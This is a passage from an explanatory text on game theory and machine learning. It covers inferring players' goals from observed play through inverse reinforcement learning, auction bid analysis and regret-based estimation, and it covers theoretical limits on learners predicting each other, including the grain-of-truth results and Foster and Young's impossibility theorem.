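Knowing a player's goals can even supply the response db/da, which a steady record of play does not contain. Let U(a, b) be the other player's own payoff. If that player best responds, then ∂U/∂b = 0 at the b they choose, and this has to remain true as a changes. It follows that

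db/da = −(∂²U/∂a∂b) / (∂²U/∂b²)

The rival firm in the earlier example earns U = b(12 − a − b). The cross derivative is −1 and the second derivative with respect to b is −2, so db/da = −½. This is the same half-unit cut as before, but the observer found it without probing.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a policy that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and searches for a reward that would make the behaviour optimal, or nearly so. The reward is usually a weighted sum of measurable features, and the task is to find the weights. Because people make mistakes, Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, assumes that a person is more likely to take a course of action u the higher its total reward R(u):

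P(u) ∝ exp(R(u))

Suppose a driver takes a fast route on 73% of days and a slow one on 27%. The odds are 2.7 to 1, so the fast route's reward is higher by ln 2.7, or about 1. If the only difference is that the fast route saves ten minutes, each minute saved is worth about 0.1. The observer can then predict that if a third route opened that was five minutes faster than the fast one, the driver would take it about 55% of the time.

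That prediction depends on the new road staying fast, but the road will fill up if other drivers also switch to it. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning models one decision-maker and treats everything else, including the other players, as part of an environment that follows fixed rules.

Treating the other players as part of the environment can also distort the inferred goals. Suppose an analyst watches a player cooperate for 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a tit-for-tat partner, and assumes the partner would cooperate whatever the player did. Under that assumption, defecting would have earned the player 5 points a round instead of 3, so the analyst must conclude that the player wants something besides their own points. If the player values each of the partner's points at α of their own, cooperating is worth 3 + 3α and defecting is worth 5, so α must be at least 2/3. Someone that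 generous would cooperate even with a partner who always defects. But the player may care only about their own points and be cooperating because the partner would retaliate, in which case they would soon stop cooperating with a partner who always defects.

Rucker and colleagues make the same simplification in their own experiment. They simulated 36 battles in a combat game and inferred rewards for one side, which had orders to assault, flank or fall back. They inferred these rewards by moving one soldier through the recording of a battle while all the others repeated their recorded movements, whatever that soldier did. A classifier identified the side's orders correctly in 26 battles (72%) using the inferred rewards and in 22 (61%) using a direct summary of behaviour, so the advantage is suggestive at best. The experiment also tested only whether the method could help recognise a strategy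 the side had already used. Predicting how the enemy would respond to a new tactic would require a simulation in which the enemy can react.

### A reserve price in an auction

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Suppose two bidders each have a private value for the item that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If one bidder's rival bids half their value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b, for any b up to 0.5. A bidder with value v then expects to earn 2b(v − b), which is highest at b = v/2. Bidding half one's value is therefore a best response to a rival who does the same, so it is an equilibrium for both to bid this way. The higher of the two values averages 2/3, so the seller receives 1/3 on average.

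The seller now considers a reserve price of 0.5, which means refusing any lower bid. No bid on record exceeds 0.5, so a seller who assumes bids won't change predicts no revenue. But a bidder with a value of 0.8, who used to bid 0.4, would rather raise their bid than drop out.

The new bids follow from the bidders' values. In equilibrium, a bidder's expected payoff rises with their value at a rate equal to their chance of winning, which is v here because they win whenever the rival's value is lower. With a reserve price of r, the payoff starts from zero at v = r, so it equals (v² − r²)/2. The bid that produces this payoff is

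b = v/2 + r²/(2v)

With r = 0.5, a bidder who values the item at 0.5 raises their bid from 0.25 to 0.5, and one who values it at 1 raises theirs from 0.5 to 0.625. The item goes unsold a quarter of the time, when both values are below 0.5, but the average price when it sells is 5/9, so expected revenue rises from 1/3 to 5/12.

| Reserve price | Revenue predicted from fixed bids | Revenue once bidders adjust |
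|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.25 | 0.292 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.417 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.333 |

A seller who relies on the fixed-bid model would also choose the wrong policy. The best reserve price in this example is 0.5, but the seller would set none, because a reserve price can only lose sales if bids never change. More records of old bids would only make the seller more confident in the wrong answer, as in Lucas's critique of economic forecasts.

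### Recovering values from bids

To make the better prediction, the seller has to know the bidders' values, but the records contain only bids. The economists Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong showed how to get from one to the other in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions* (2000). Let G(b) be the proportion of the rival's bids below b, and g(b) the density of those bids near b. Raising a bid slightly increases the chance of winning in proportion to g(b), and each extra win is worth v − b. It also means paying more in the G(b) of auctions that the bidder would have won anyway. At the best bid the two effects balance, so (v − b)g(b) = G(b), and

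v = b + G(b)/g(b)

The seller can estimate everything on the right-hand side from the records. (With n bidders, the last term is divided by n − 1.) In the example without a reserve price, 60% of bids are below 0.3 and the density of bids is 2, so someone who bids 0.3 has a value of 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6. The seller does this for every bid to get the distribution of values, then works out the equilibrium under the proposed reserve price.

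The same formula works after the change. A bidder who values the item at 1 now bids 0.625. All of the rival's bids are lower, and their density at 0.625 is 8/3, so the formula gives a value of 0.625 + 3/8 = 1, the same as before.

However, the formula gives true values only if the bidders are best responding to one another. Suppose they are inexperienced and bid 60% of their values. Their bids are then spread evenly from 0 to 0.6, and the formula again doubles each bid, so it overestimates every value by 20%. Any inference about goals depends on an assumption about how players turn goals into moves, and the observer has to choose an assumption that suits the players.

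### Assuming that play is in equilibrium

In equilibrium, each player best responds to what the others actually do. Assuming equilibrium is therefore convenient, because an observer who has recorded the others' moves doesn't need to estimate each player's beliefs separately. The assumption is most plausible when experienced players have faced the same situation many times.

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2013) presents a version that tolerates imperfect play. The observer knows the features of each outcome, such as every driver's travel time and fuel use, but not how much the players care about each one. The method considers simple deviations, such as "whenever you would take the highway, take the back road", and calculates how each would have changed the features. It then looks for a prediction in which, whatever weights the players place on the features, they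 would gain no more by deviating than they would have in the observed play. Many predictions usually meet this condition, so the method chooses the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out and adds the fewest further assumptions. If the observed play was close to an equilibrium, the prediction is too. The equilibrium may be a correlated one, in which players coordinate through a shared signal such as a traffic light.

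Waugh and colleagues tested this on the seven simulated drivers. The method came close to its best accuracy after only 16 observations. Counting how often each combination of routes occurred did better, but only after about 10,000 observations. They then changed the game and predicted the drivers' choices without any new observations. The comparison method, logistic regression, used the same features but ignored the game's strategic side. The table shows the prediction error as log loss, and a perfect model would score about 2.7.

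| Change to the game | Logistic regression | Inverse equilibrium method |
|---|---|---|
| A new highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| An eighth driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel economy matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks | 3.345 | 2.965 |

The counting method couldn't compete here because it couldn't predict choices in a game it had not seen. But these drivers were programmed to play close to an equilibrium, which suits the method that infers goals.

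In a harder test, Waugh and colleagues used 15 years of quarterly tax records to predict whether each of six real mid-priced hotel chains would open or close a hotel in 40 Texas counties. Compared with a model that ignored the features of each county, the inverse equilibrium method reduced prediction error on held-out data by 6.3%, inverse reinforcement learning that treated each chain separately by 4.3%, and logistic regression by 2.6%. All three were about equally good at predicting whether any chain would act, but the inverse equilibrium method was better at predicting which one, where one would expect competition between chains to matter. The gains are modest, partly because in more than 80% of the quarters no chain opened or closed a hotel.

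These are single-decision games, or repeated ones treated as a series of single decisions. Yu, Song and Ermon's *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) extends the approach to games in which each move changes the situation the players face next. It assumes that players make noisy best responses to one another. One part of the program generates behaviour from the estimated rewards, and another tries to tell it apart from the recorded behaviour. The results show where the estimated rewards need to change.

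Dragan gives three reasons for not assuming equilibrium when a robot interacts with a person. Computing an equilibrium is intractable for realistic tasks. When the robot and the person have different goals, there are usually many equilibria, and the robot can't tell which one the person has in mind. And people don't solve games when they carry out everyday tasks. Waugh and colleagues found some support for the last point in laboratory data on four-player market-entry games, where the Nash equilibrium described people's behavior poorly.

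### Assuming that players are learning and have low regret

Online advertising auctions rarely settle into an equilibrium, because competitors come and go, search terms rise and fall in popularity, and the platform runs its own experiments. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) therefore replaces equilibrium with the weaker assumption that advertisers learn well enough to have low regret. This means that an advertiser's average payoff over the period is not much worse than the best single bid would have earned against the same competing bids. Many learning algorithms achieve this, so the observer doesn't need to know which one the advertiser uses.

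Each bid that the advertiser could have made puts a limit on what a click is worth to them. If switching to that bid would have changed the number of clicks by ΔP and the cost by ΔC, then a value per click of v and a regret of at most ε require

vΔP ≤ ΔC + ε

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 2 more clicks a day for an extra $3, and a lower bid would have lost 3 clicks a day and saved $3. If the advertiser has no regret, v is at most $1.50, the price of each extra click, and at least $1, the saving on each lost click. If its regret may be as high as 60 cents a day, v is between $0.80 and $1.80.

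Sometimes no value per click is consistent with zero regret. If the lower bid would have saved $4.80 instead of $3, the advertiser must value a click at $1.60 or more, but the higher bid still implies $1.50 or less. If the observer allows a regret of 12 cents a day, the two limits meet at $1.56. The observer can use $1.56 as a single estimate because it is the value that gives the advertiser's bidding the least regret. Nekipelov and colleagues do much the same, but measure regret relative to the advertiser's payoff so that they can compare large and small advertisers.

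They applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing search engine, choosing accounts that changed their bids often and so were probably using algorithms. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. For about 30% of the listings (individual advertisements with their own bids), the smallest regret consistent with the data was almost zero. For the rest, it was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which suggests that many were still learning. An analyst who assumed equilibrium would have treated all of these bids as best responses. Weakening that assumption sacrifices little precision, because the margin of error shrinks almost as fast with more data as it does under equilibrium.

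Nobody outside those firms knows what a click was worth to them, so the Bing data can't show whether the estimates were right. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016), Nisan and Noti tested the method in a laboratory auction where they had set the values. They report that its estimates were at least as accurate as those based on equilibrium. But players with low values tended to bid too much, so their regret was not in fact low.

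The method also assumes that values stay fixed for the whole period. For a few listings, it implied that the advertiser was bidding more than a click was worth. Nekipelov and colleagues suspect that a market shock changed the value during the week.

A more basic limitation is that this kind of regret leaves out how the other players would have responded, so a player who cooperates for 20 rounds with a tit-for-tat partner has a regret of 2 points a round. The low-regret method would lead us to conclude that this player was either generous or a poor learner, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did. The method allows for players who are still learning but not for players who consider how they influence others, so it is better suited to a busy advertising market than to two firms that watch each other closely.

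### Assuming a best response to a visible leader

When one player (the follower) can see what another (the leader) is doing and react, the observer can assume that the follower best responds to the leader's visible plan. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to self-driving cars. Such cars usually predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way. A car that does this may wait a long time to merge into heavy traffic, because it doesn't take into account that another driver would slow down if it started to move over.

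Sadigh and colleagues first used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a driver's goals from driving in a simulator. The features included speed, position in the lane and distance from other cars. For each possible manoeuvre, the autonomous car calculates how a driver with those goals would best respond, then chooses the manoeuvre with the best outcome given that response. It carries out only the first step, observes what the driver has done and plans again. The program finds the best manoeuvre using the equation for dV/da with the second-order effect included, and calculates db/da from the driver's goals with the formula at the start of this section.

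Ten licensed drivers tested the system in a simulator. The researchers gave the car an additional objective, such as making the person slow down, and compared it with a car that lacked that objective. The car slowed people down by merging in front of them, and got them to move into a third lane by blocking the other two. At an intersection, it got them to go first by backing up slightly. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres individually. All three effects were statistically significant, although people did not react exactly as the model predicted. The inferred goals were good enough to predict the direction of people's reactions, but the drivers may not have had those goals, since someone who brakes out of habit whenever a car pulls in front would react in much the same way.

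This model is easier to compute than an equilibrium and probably closer to how people drive. It is plausible over a few seconds, when a driver can see roughly what the car is about to do. It is less plausible if the driver tries to influence the car in return, for example by speeding up to keep it from merging, because the model assumes that only the car plans around the other's reactions.

The first version also used the same goals for every driver. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), the car estimates each driver's goals on the road, partly by probing. For example, it might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver there is paying attention. Suppose an attentive driver brakes 88% of the time when the car does this, and a distracted one 50% of the time. If the car initially considers both equally likely, seeing the driver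 brake raises the probability of "attentive" from 50% to 64%. If the car stays in its lane, neither driver has a reason to brake and the car learns nothing. In tests with eight people, who each drove both attentively and while playing a game on a phone, probing identified distracted driving better than passive observation did.

Passive observation can be misleading as well as uninformative. In the simulations of *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a car that never tested the driver behind it gave that driver no opportunity to show a preference for a higher speed, so it inferred that the driver wanted to go no faster than the car itself.

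Dragan notes that people who know a machine is learning from them may also start to teach it, choosing actions that make their goals clear over those they would otherwise choose. Players with opposing interests may instead disguise their goals, as discussed in a later section.

### When different goals fit the same play

Even with a perfect record of play and a correct assumption about how players choose their actions, several goals may explain the same behaviour. Waugh and colleagues point out that a player who cares about nothing is consistent with any behaviour, since every action is then equally good. Inverse reinforcement learning needs an additional rule to exclude this explanation, and less trivial ambiguities remain even then.

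In the earlier game, two players choose A or B, and each earns a point if their choices differ. Suppose the first player always chooses A and the second always chooses B. Both may want their choices to differ, as the rules suggest, or the first may simply like A and the second B. The record fits both explanations equally well. But if the second player switched to A, a first player who wanted to differ would move to B, while one who liked A would stay.

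The auction has a similar ambiguity. Suppose bids are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. The bidders may have values of up to 1.2 and care only about their average profit, in which case they bid half their value. Or they may have values of up to 1 and dislike risk, so that a profit of x is worth x^(2/3) to them. They then bid 60% of their value, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning. Both explanations predict the same bids, but if the seller sets a reserve price of 1, the item will still sell about 31% of the time in the first case and never in the second.

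Auctions with a different number of bidders can distinguish the two explanations, but more auctions of the same kind would not. With a third bidder, the highest bids would rise to 0.80 under the first explanation and to 0.75 under the second. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong used this kind of variation in 2009 to separate bidders' attitudes to risk from their values. The method works only if the number of bidders is unrelated to what the item is worth. If attractive items draw more bidders, the observer can't tell whether bids rose because of the competition or because the values were higher.

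When the observer can't change the conditions, one option is to keep all the goals that fit. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this whole set instead of selecting one goal from it. The observer can then check whether a decision would be right under all of them. For example, a seller who is unsure about the bidders' attitude to risk should avoid a reserve price of 1, but would earn more with a reserve of 0.5 than with none under either explanation. Waugh and colleagues' method similarly requires its condition on predictions to hold for every possible set of weights.

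Knowing the goals exactly would still not always be enough to predict behaviour. If the two players in the A-or-B game do want to differ, they could settle on either of two equilibria, A and B or B and A. Past play is a reasonable guide to which one they will choose while the game stays the same, but after a change in the rules or the players, they may settle on the other one, even though neither player's goals have changed.

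## How well two learners can predict each other

In the A-or-B game, each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to choose, so an observer who knows their goals still needs a model of their expectations. If both players model each other, my model of you must contain your model of me, which contains my model of you, and so on. Influence learning and level-k models stop this regress after a few steps. Game theorists and computer scientists have also studied what happens when neither player cuts the regress off, and whether two players who keep learning from the record of play will eventually predict each other.

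### Beliefs about beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes one decision-maker who can't see the state of the world directly. She keeps a probability for each possible state, updates it with Bayes' rule after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected total payoff. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends this to interactive POMDPs, in which the unknown state includes both the physical world and a model of the other player. That model can include the other player's own beliefs.

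They illustrate the idea with a game in which a tiger stands behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1. A player who listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the last round, opening a door beats listening only for a player who is more than 90% sure, because at 90% the expected payoff of opening is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. One growl makes a player only 85% sure, but two from the same side raise the probability to 97%.

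In the two-player version, the tiger moves to a random door whenever either player opens one, which makes earlier growls useless. Each player therefore wants to predict whether the other is about to open a door, which depends on what the other has heard. Suppose one player knows that the other starts with no idea where the tiger is and so will begin by listening. If both listen twice, the other player has a 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% chance of hearing both growls from the same side. If one round then remains, the first player should expect the other to open a door with that probability.

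A model that treats the other player as random noise can't make such a forecast. In one of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's examples, the noise model assumes a 20% chance that the other player opens a door in every round. Under the interactive model, the chance is only 3.4% after one round of listening, with two rounds left. The interactive model's better forecasts give the observer a higher expected payoff.

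If the other player also has beliefs about the observer, the nesting never ends and no program can compute the best plan exactly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore limit the nesting to a finite number of levels. A level-0 player treats everyone else as noise and, as in cognitive hierarchy models, a player at each higher level considers only the levels below. A program can then solve the levels in order, starting from level 0.

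Even so, the computation grows exponentially with the number of levels. If a player considers M models of the other at each level, a player at level l has to solve on the order of M^l ordinary POMDPs, or about 1,000 for ten models and three levels. Each of these is hard to solve. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduced the work of tracking nested beliefs by tracking only a random sample of them, but their method does not reduce the number of possible plans.

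The cut-off also prevents players from correctly modeling opponents as sophisticated as themselves. A level-2 player considers no opponent above level 1, so when two level-2 players meet, each has ruled out the kind of player they are facing. The same problem occurs at every finite level. Each player can still forecast well if the other happens to move as a lower-level player would. A moderately deep model may also be good enough against people, since they seem to stop after two or three steps.

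### A grain of truth

Players who learn from past moves might not need to work out how deeply the other one reasons. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer considered players who repeat a game forever, see every move, update their beliefs with Bayes' rule and best respond to those beliefs. They proved that such players almost surely learn to predict one another if each player's initial beliefs give some weight, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, a condition they called a "grain of truth". Under this condition, the players' behavior also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

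This is because a forecaster who gives some weight to the truth can be wrong only a limited number of times. Suppose you give 1% weight to my actual strategy. Then the probability you assign to a record of our play, of any length, is at least 1% of the probability my strategy gives it. Each time I am certain to cooperate and you forecast cooperation with probability 90% or less, the ratio of the first probability to the second falls by at least a tenth. Since 0.9^44 is less than 1%, this can happen in at most 43 rounds, even if we play forever.

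The other player's strategy doesn't have to be simple for you to predict it. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the prediction guarantee does not require stationarity, so it also covers players who are learning. It holds despite the feedback loop between you if you gave some weight to the way the other player responds.

It is hard to find a set of strategies that players can hold beliefs about and that also contains their best responses to those beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in the prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in their set cooperates until some round t, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. One of the strategies never defects first. Whatever probabilities a player assigns to these strategies, the set contains a best response. Two players who choose such best responses therefore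 end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding tit-for-tat to the set can leave a player's best response outside it. A player who expects a defection in round 5 might now defect first and then try cooperating again in case the partner is a forgiving tit-for-tat player, and no strategy in the enlarged set does that.

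### Why best responses escape the set

John Nachbar argued in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) that this problem is typical. The repeated game of matching pennies shows why. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins match, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose each assumes, as in fictitious play, that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. As Foster and Young explain in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), these beliefs lead both players to act in a way that neither thought possible. A matcher who expects heads with probability 55% plays heads with certainty, not 55% of the time, because heads is the better bet. He switches to playing tails with certainty once the record favours tails.

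Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing strategy to the mismatcher's beliefs restarts the problem. Once she considers the matcher's actual rule, her beliefs and best response change. The new response may not be in the set the matcher considers. If he adds it, his own best response may change again, leaving the mismatcher's beliefs incomplete once more. The players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

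Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, set out Nachbar's theorem as a conflict between four conditions. In games such as matching pennies, no set of strategies can satisfy all of them:

- The players learn to predict each other.
- The set still contains a strategy after a simple change, such as swapping heads and tails.
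- For every randomised strategy in the set, there is a deterministic one that always chooses moves to which the randomised strategy gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response in the set.

This theorem leaves open whether players who don't choose from such a set, or don't use Bayes' rule at all, could do better. Foster and Young showed that in some games they can't.

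### Foster and Young's argument

If the prize in matching pennies is always a dollar and both players know it, the only equilibrium is for each to play heads half the time. Neither can predict the other's next move, but each can correctly predict the probability of heads, which Foster and Young count as successful prediction.

They then change the prizes. If both players show heads, the mismatcher buys the matcher an ice cream, and if both show tails, a milkshake. If the coins differ, the matcher buys the mismatcher a coke or a bag of chips. Each player's tastes stay the same throughout the game, but the other player doesn't know them. We first assume that both players care only about the current round.

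Suppose the mismatcher has alternated between tails and heads for ten rounds, ending with heads. The matcher predicts tails, so he plays tails. But if the mismatcher also predicts well, she foresees this and plays heads, and the matcher's prediction is wrong. Any other pair of firm predictions fails in the same way, because one player always has a reason to switch. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising.

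A rational player randomises only when both moves have exactly the same expected payoff. Suppose losing costs the mismatcher 1 and a coke is worth 1 to her, while the chips are worth c. If she expects the matcher to play heads with probability 0.48, the two moves give her

heads: −0.48 + 0.52c

tails: 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04

These are equal only if c is exactly 11/13, or about 0.846. If c is 0.85, she plays heads with certainty.

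Foster and Young assume that each player's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before play starts. A player's forecast can depend only on her initial beliefs and the moves she has seen. After ten rounds there are 4^10, or about a million, possible records of play, so she can have at most that many different forecasts. For each forecast, she is indifferent at only one value of c, and the chance that a draw from a continuous range hits one of a million exact values is zero. The chance is still zero if we include every possible record in every later round.

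So neither player ever randomises, and in each round at least one of them forecasts badly. If the prizes are worth about the same, the player who loses a round must have given the other's move a probability of at most about one half, although the other was certain to make it.

James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. It is harder to extend to patient players, because they can use elaborate conditional strategies that might be predictable without any randomising. Foster and Young's proof relies on one player's gain being nearly the other's loss. Each player can get about zero on average by tossing a fair coin, so if both forecast well, neither can expect to get much more than zero. But if one were nearly certain to play tails in the next round, the other could foresee this, win that round and toss coins from then on, which would earn more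 than zero. Good forecasting therefore requires both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. To do that, a player must be exactly indifferent between two long-term plans. Foster and Young show that the payoffs also satisfy this more complicated condition with probability zero.

### What the theorem covers

The theorem starts with a two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every Nash equilibrium gives every move a positive probability. It adds a small random amount to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Each player knows the distribution but sees only their own payoffs. The players repeat the game forever, see each other's moves and always maximise their expected payoffs. If the random amounts are small enough, it is almost certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other and that play does not come close to a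 Nash equilibrium.

Here, players learn to predict if the average squared error of their next-round forecasts falls to zero. They can meet this standard even if they occasionally make bad forecasts. According to the 2001 abstract, the forecast probability of some move is substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time".

The theorem makes no assumption about how players learn, so it covers Bayesian players with any initial beliefs. It applies even to players who know the distribution of possible tastes and correctly update it from the record. Their forecasts are right on average across all the opponents who might have produced that record, but wrong for almost every individual opponent.

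Foster and Young's result does not cover every game. Two players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may well learn to predict each other, because correctly predicting cooperation need not give either of them a reason to change. Foster and Young extend the result to any game with a finite number of players and moves if the random amounts follow a normal distribution, but only with some positive probability. This works because normal draws are occasionally large enough to turn almost any game into something like matching pennies.

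The theorem also assumes that players strictly maximise their expected payoffs, so it doesn't cover the error-prone, slightly irrational players that inverse reinforcement learning assumes. For such players, a tiny advantage for heads might raise the probability of choosing it from 50% to only 51%. Two of them could both forecast nearly even odds and both be right.

### Predictable averages

The theorem also does not prevent an outsider from finding regularities in the players' average behaviour. The table shows ten rounds of matching pennies between two players who use fictitious play. The matcher starts with weights of 1.5 on heads and 2 on tails, and the mismatcher with 2 on heads and 1.5 on tails.

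| Round | Matcher's forecast of heads | Mismatcher's move | Mismatcher's forecast of heads | Matcher's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | tails | 57% | tails |
| 2 | 33% | heads | 44% | tails |
| 3 | 45% | heads | 36% | tails |
| 4 | 54% | heads | 31% | heads |
| 5 | 60% | heads | 40% | heads |
| 6 | 65% | heads | 47% | heads |
| 7 | 68% | tails | 53% | heads |
| 8 | 62% | tails | 57% | heads |
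| 9 | 57% | tails | 61% | heads |
| 10 | 52% | tails | 64% | heads |

Over a long game, both players' frequencies of heads approach one half, the equilibrium value. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies in fictitious play approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. But as in the A-or-B game, the players' forecasts stay fairly close to 50% even though the rule determines every move. An outsider who looks only at the averages would miss this and conclude that the players have learned the equilibrium.

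A bystander could do much better by predicting that each player will repeat their last move. In these ten rounds, that prediction would have been right 15 times out of 18. But if one player started acting on it, the other would see a different record and the pattern would change.

Outside zero-sum games, even the averages may never settle. Lloyd Shapley gave the standard example in 1964. One version is rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 1, and losers and players who tie get nothing. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. But from almost any starting weights, fictitious play cycles through six outcomes, such as rock against paper followed by scissors against paper. Each outcome eventually repeats for about 47% more rounds than the one before it, because players need more new evidence to outweigh a longer record. As a result, the share of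 rounds in which a player has chosen rock keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) that players can do better on average if their forecasts are calibrated. With calibrated forecasts, for example, the other player shows heads in 70% of the rounds in which the forecast for heads was 70%. If all players best respond to calibrated forecasts, the long-run frequencies of their joint moves approach the set of correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, no player could gain by consistently replacing one move with another. Players can produce calibrated forecasts against any opponent if they randomise the forecasts slightly so that the opponent can't anticipate them.

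In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, for example, the players are in a correlated equilibrium if they spread their play evenly over the six outcomes that aren't ties. A player who chooses rock then faces paper half the time and scissors half the time, and wins half of those rounds. Switching to scissors would also win half, and switching to paper would win none. Each player averages 1/2 per round, compared with 1/3 in the Nash equilibrium. The shared record of past play can act as the signal that coordinates them, so nobody has to arrange it.

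Foster and Vohra's result is compatible with the impossibility theorem because calibration is a much weaker standard than accurate prediction. If the other player alternates between heads and tails, forecasting a 50% chance of heads in every round is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help you choose a move.

### Beliefs that include players like oneself

Another approach constructs a set of strategies that does contain its own best responses. If two players' programs each try to simulate the other, neither ever finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoid this by giving both players access to a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs. A player can ask it whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program also consults the oracle.

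The oracle avoids paradox by answering some questions at random. For example, a program could ask whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, and then output whichever the oracle says is less likely. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle gives each answer half the time. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is false. The definition lets the oracle randomise when the true probability equals p, as it does here, and also when the program might never finish.

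With the oracle's help, players can choose from a set that contains every computable strategy, including tit-for-tat and fictitious play. The set also contains best responses to beliefs about the whole set, so Bayesian players who give some probability to every strategy in it have a grain of truth about one another. Wyeth and colleagues write that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove the solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with these beliefs come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium.

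These results avoid the impossibility theorems by breaking their assumptions. The set violates the third of Nachbar's conditions above, because it contains randomised strategies that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's argument does not apply here because it assumes payoffs that can be any real number, whereas the possible games and strategies here form a list. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs so that two moves have exactly equal value, which has probability zero in Foster and Young's setting.

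But the players have to share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify for people in general. They suggest that this assumption may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single system. Also, no ordinary program can compute the oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate one, with answers that eventually come as close as you like to the right ones, but you can't tell from its output when they are close enough.

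A grain of truth isn't enough if the players don't know what game they are in. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player in matching pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the other always plays heads and loses two rounds out of three. The loser never tries anything else because she starts out believing that if she did, she would probably never earn anything again. Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. This makes players explore enough that, in any computable game, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1.

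Meulemans and colleagues' "embedded" agents predict their own actions along with everything else, so an agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma with our usual payoffs, if an agent thinks its partner will make the same choice with probability s, it expects 3s from cooperating and s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s from defecting. Cooperation looks better if s is above 5/7, as it is when the partner is an exact copy. An agent that treats the partner's choice as independent of its own would defect however likely it thought the partner was to cooperate.

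This leads to different equilibria. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent best responds to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how closely the others resemble it. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents respond to the actual similarities between them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium and, under further conditions, to an embedded equilibrium. The grain of truth comes from an alternative to reflective oracles, a prediction method that can reason consistently about worlds containing other users of the same method.

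The agents no longer have to reach a Nash equilibrium, but decision theorists disagree about whether they should. Many hold that a choice should be judged only by what it causes, and that an agent is therefore still right to defect against a copy of itself. The method is also an idealisation, although *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) relates a practical training method to these equilibria. A later section describes the paper's experiments.

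### Recognising the limit in practice

Poor forecasts usually have more ordinary causes than the limits proved by impossibility theorems. If the cause is too little data, the error shrinks as the observer records more rounds. Recording four times as many rounds roughly halves the sampling error in an estimated frequency. If the error on new rounds stops falling after several hundred rounds, more data of the same kind probably won't help.

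Several explanations remain. The other player may be choosing by coin toss, in which case a forecast of 50% is correct and the errors show no pattern. The model may leave out something that matters, such as the move before last, in which case including it improves the forecasts and the improvement lasts. Or the two learners may be adapting to each other, in which case the improvement disappears once the observer begins to act on the better forecasts. The same thing can happen again when the observer adds another missing strategy or another level of reasoning.

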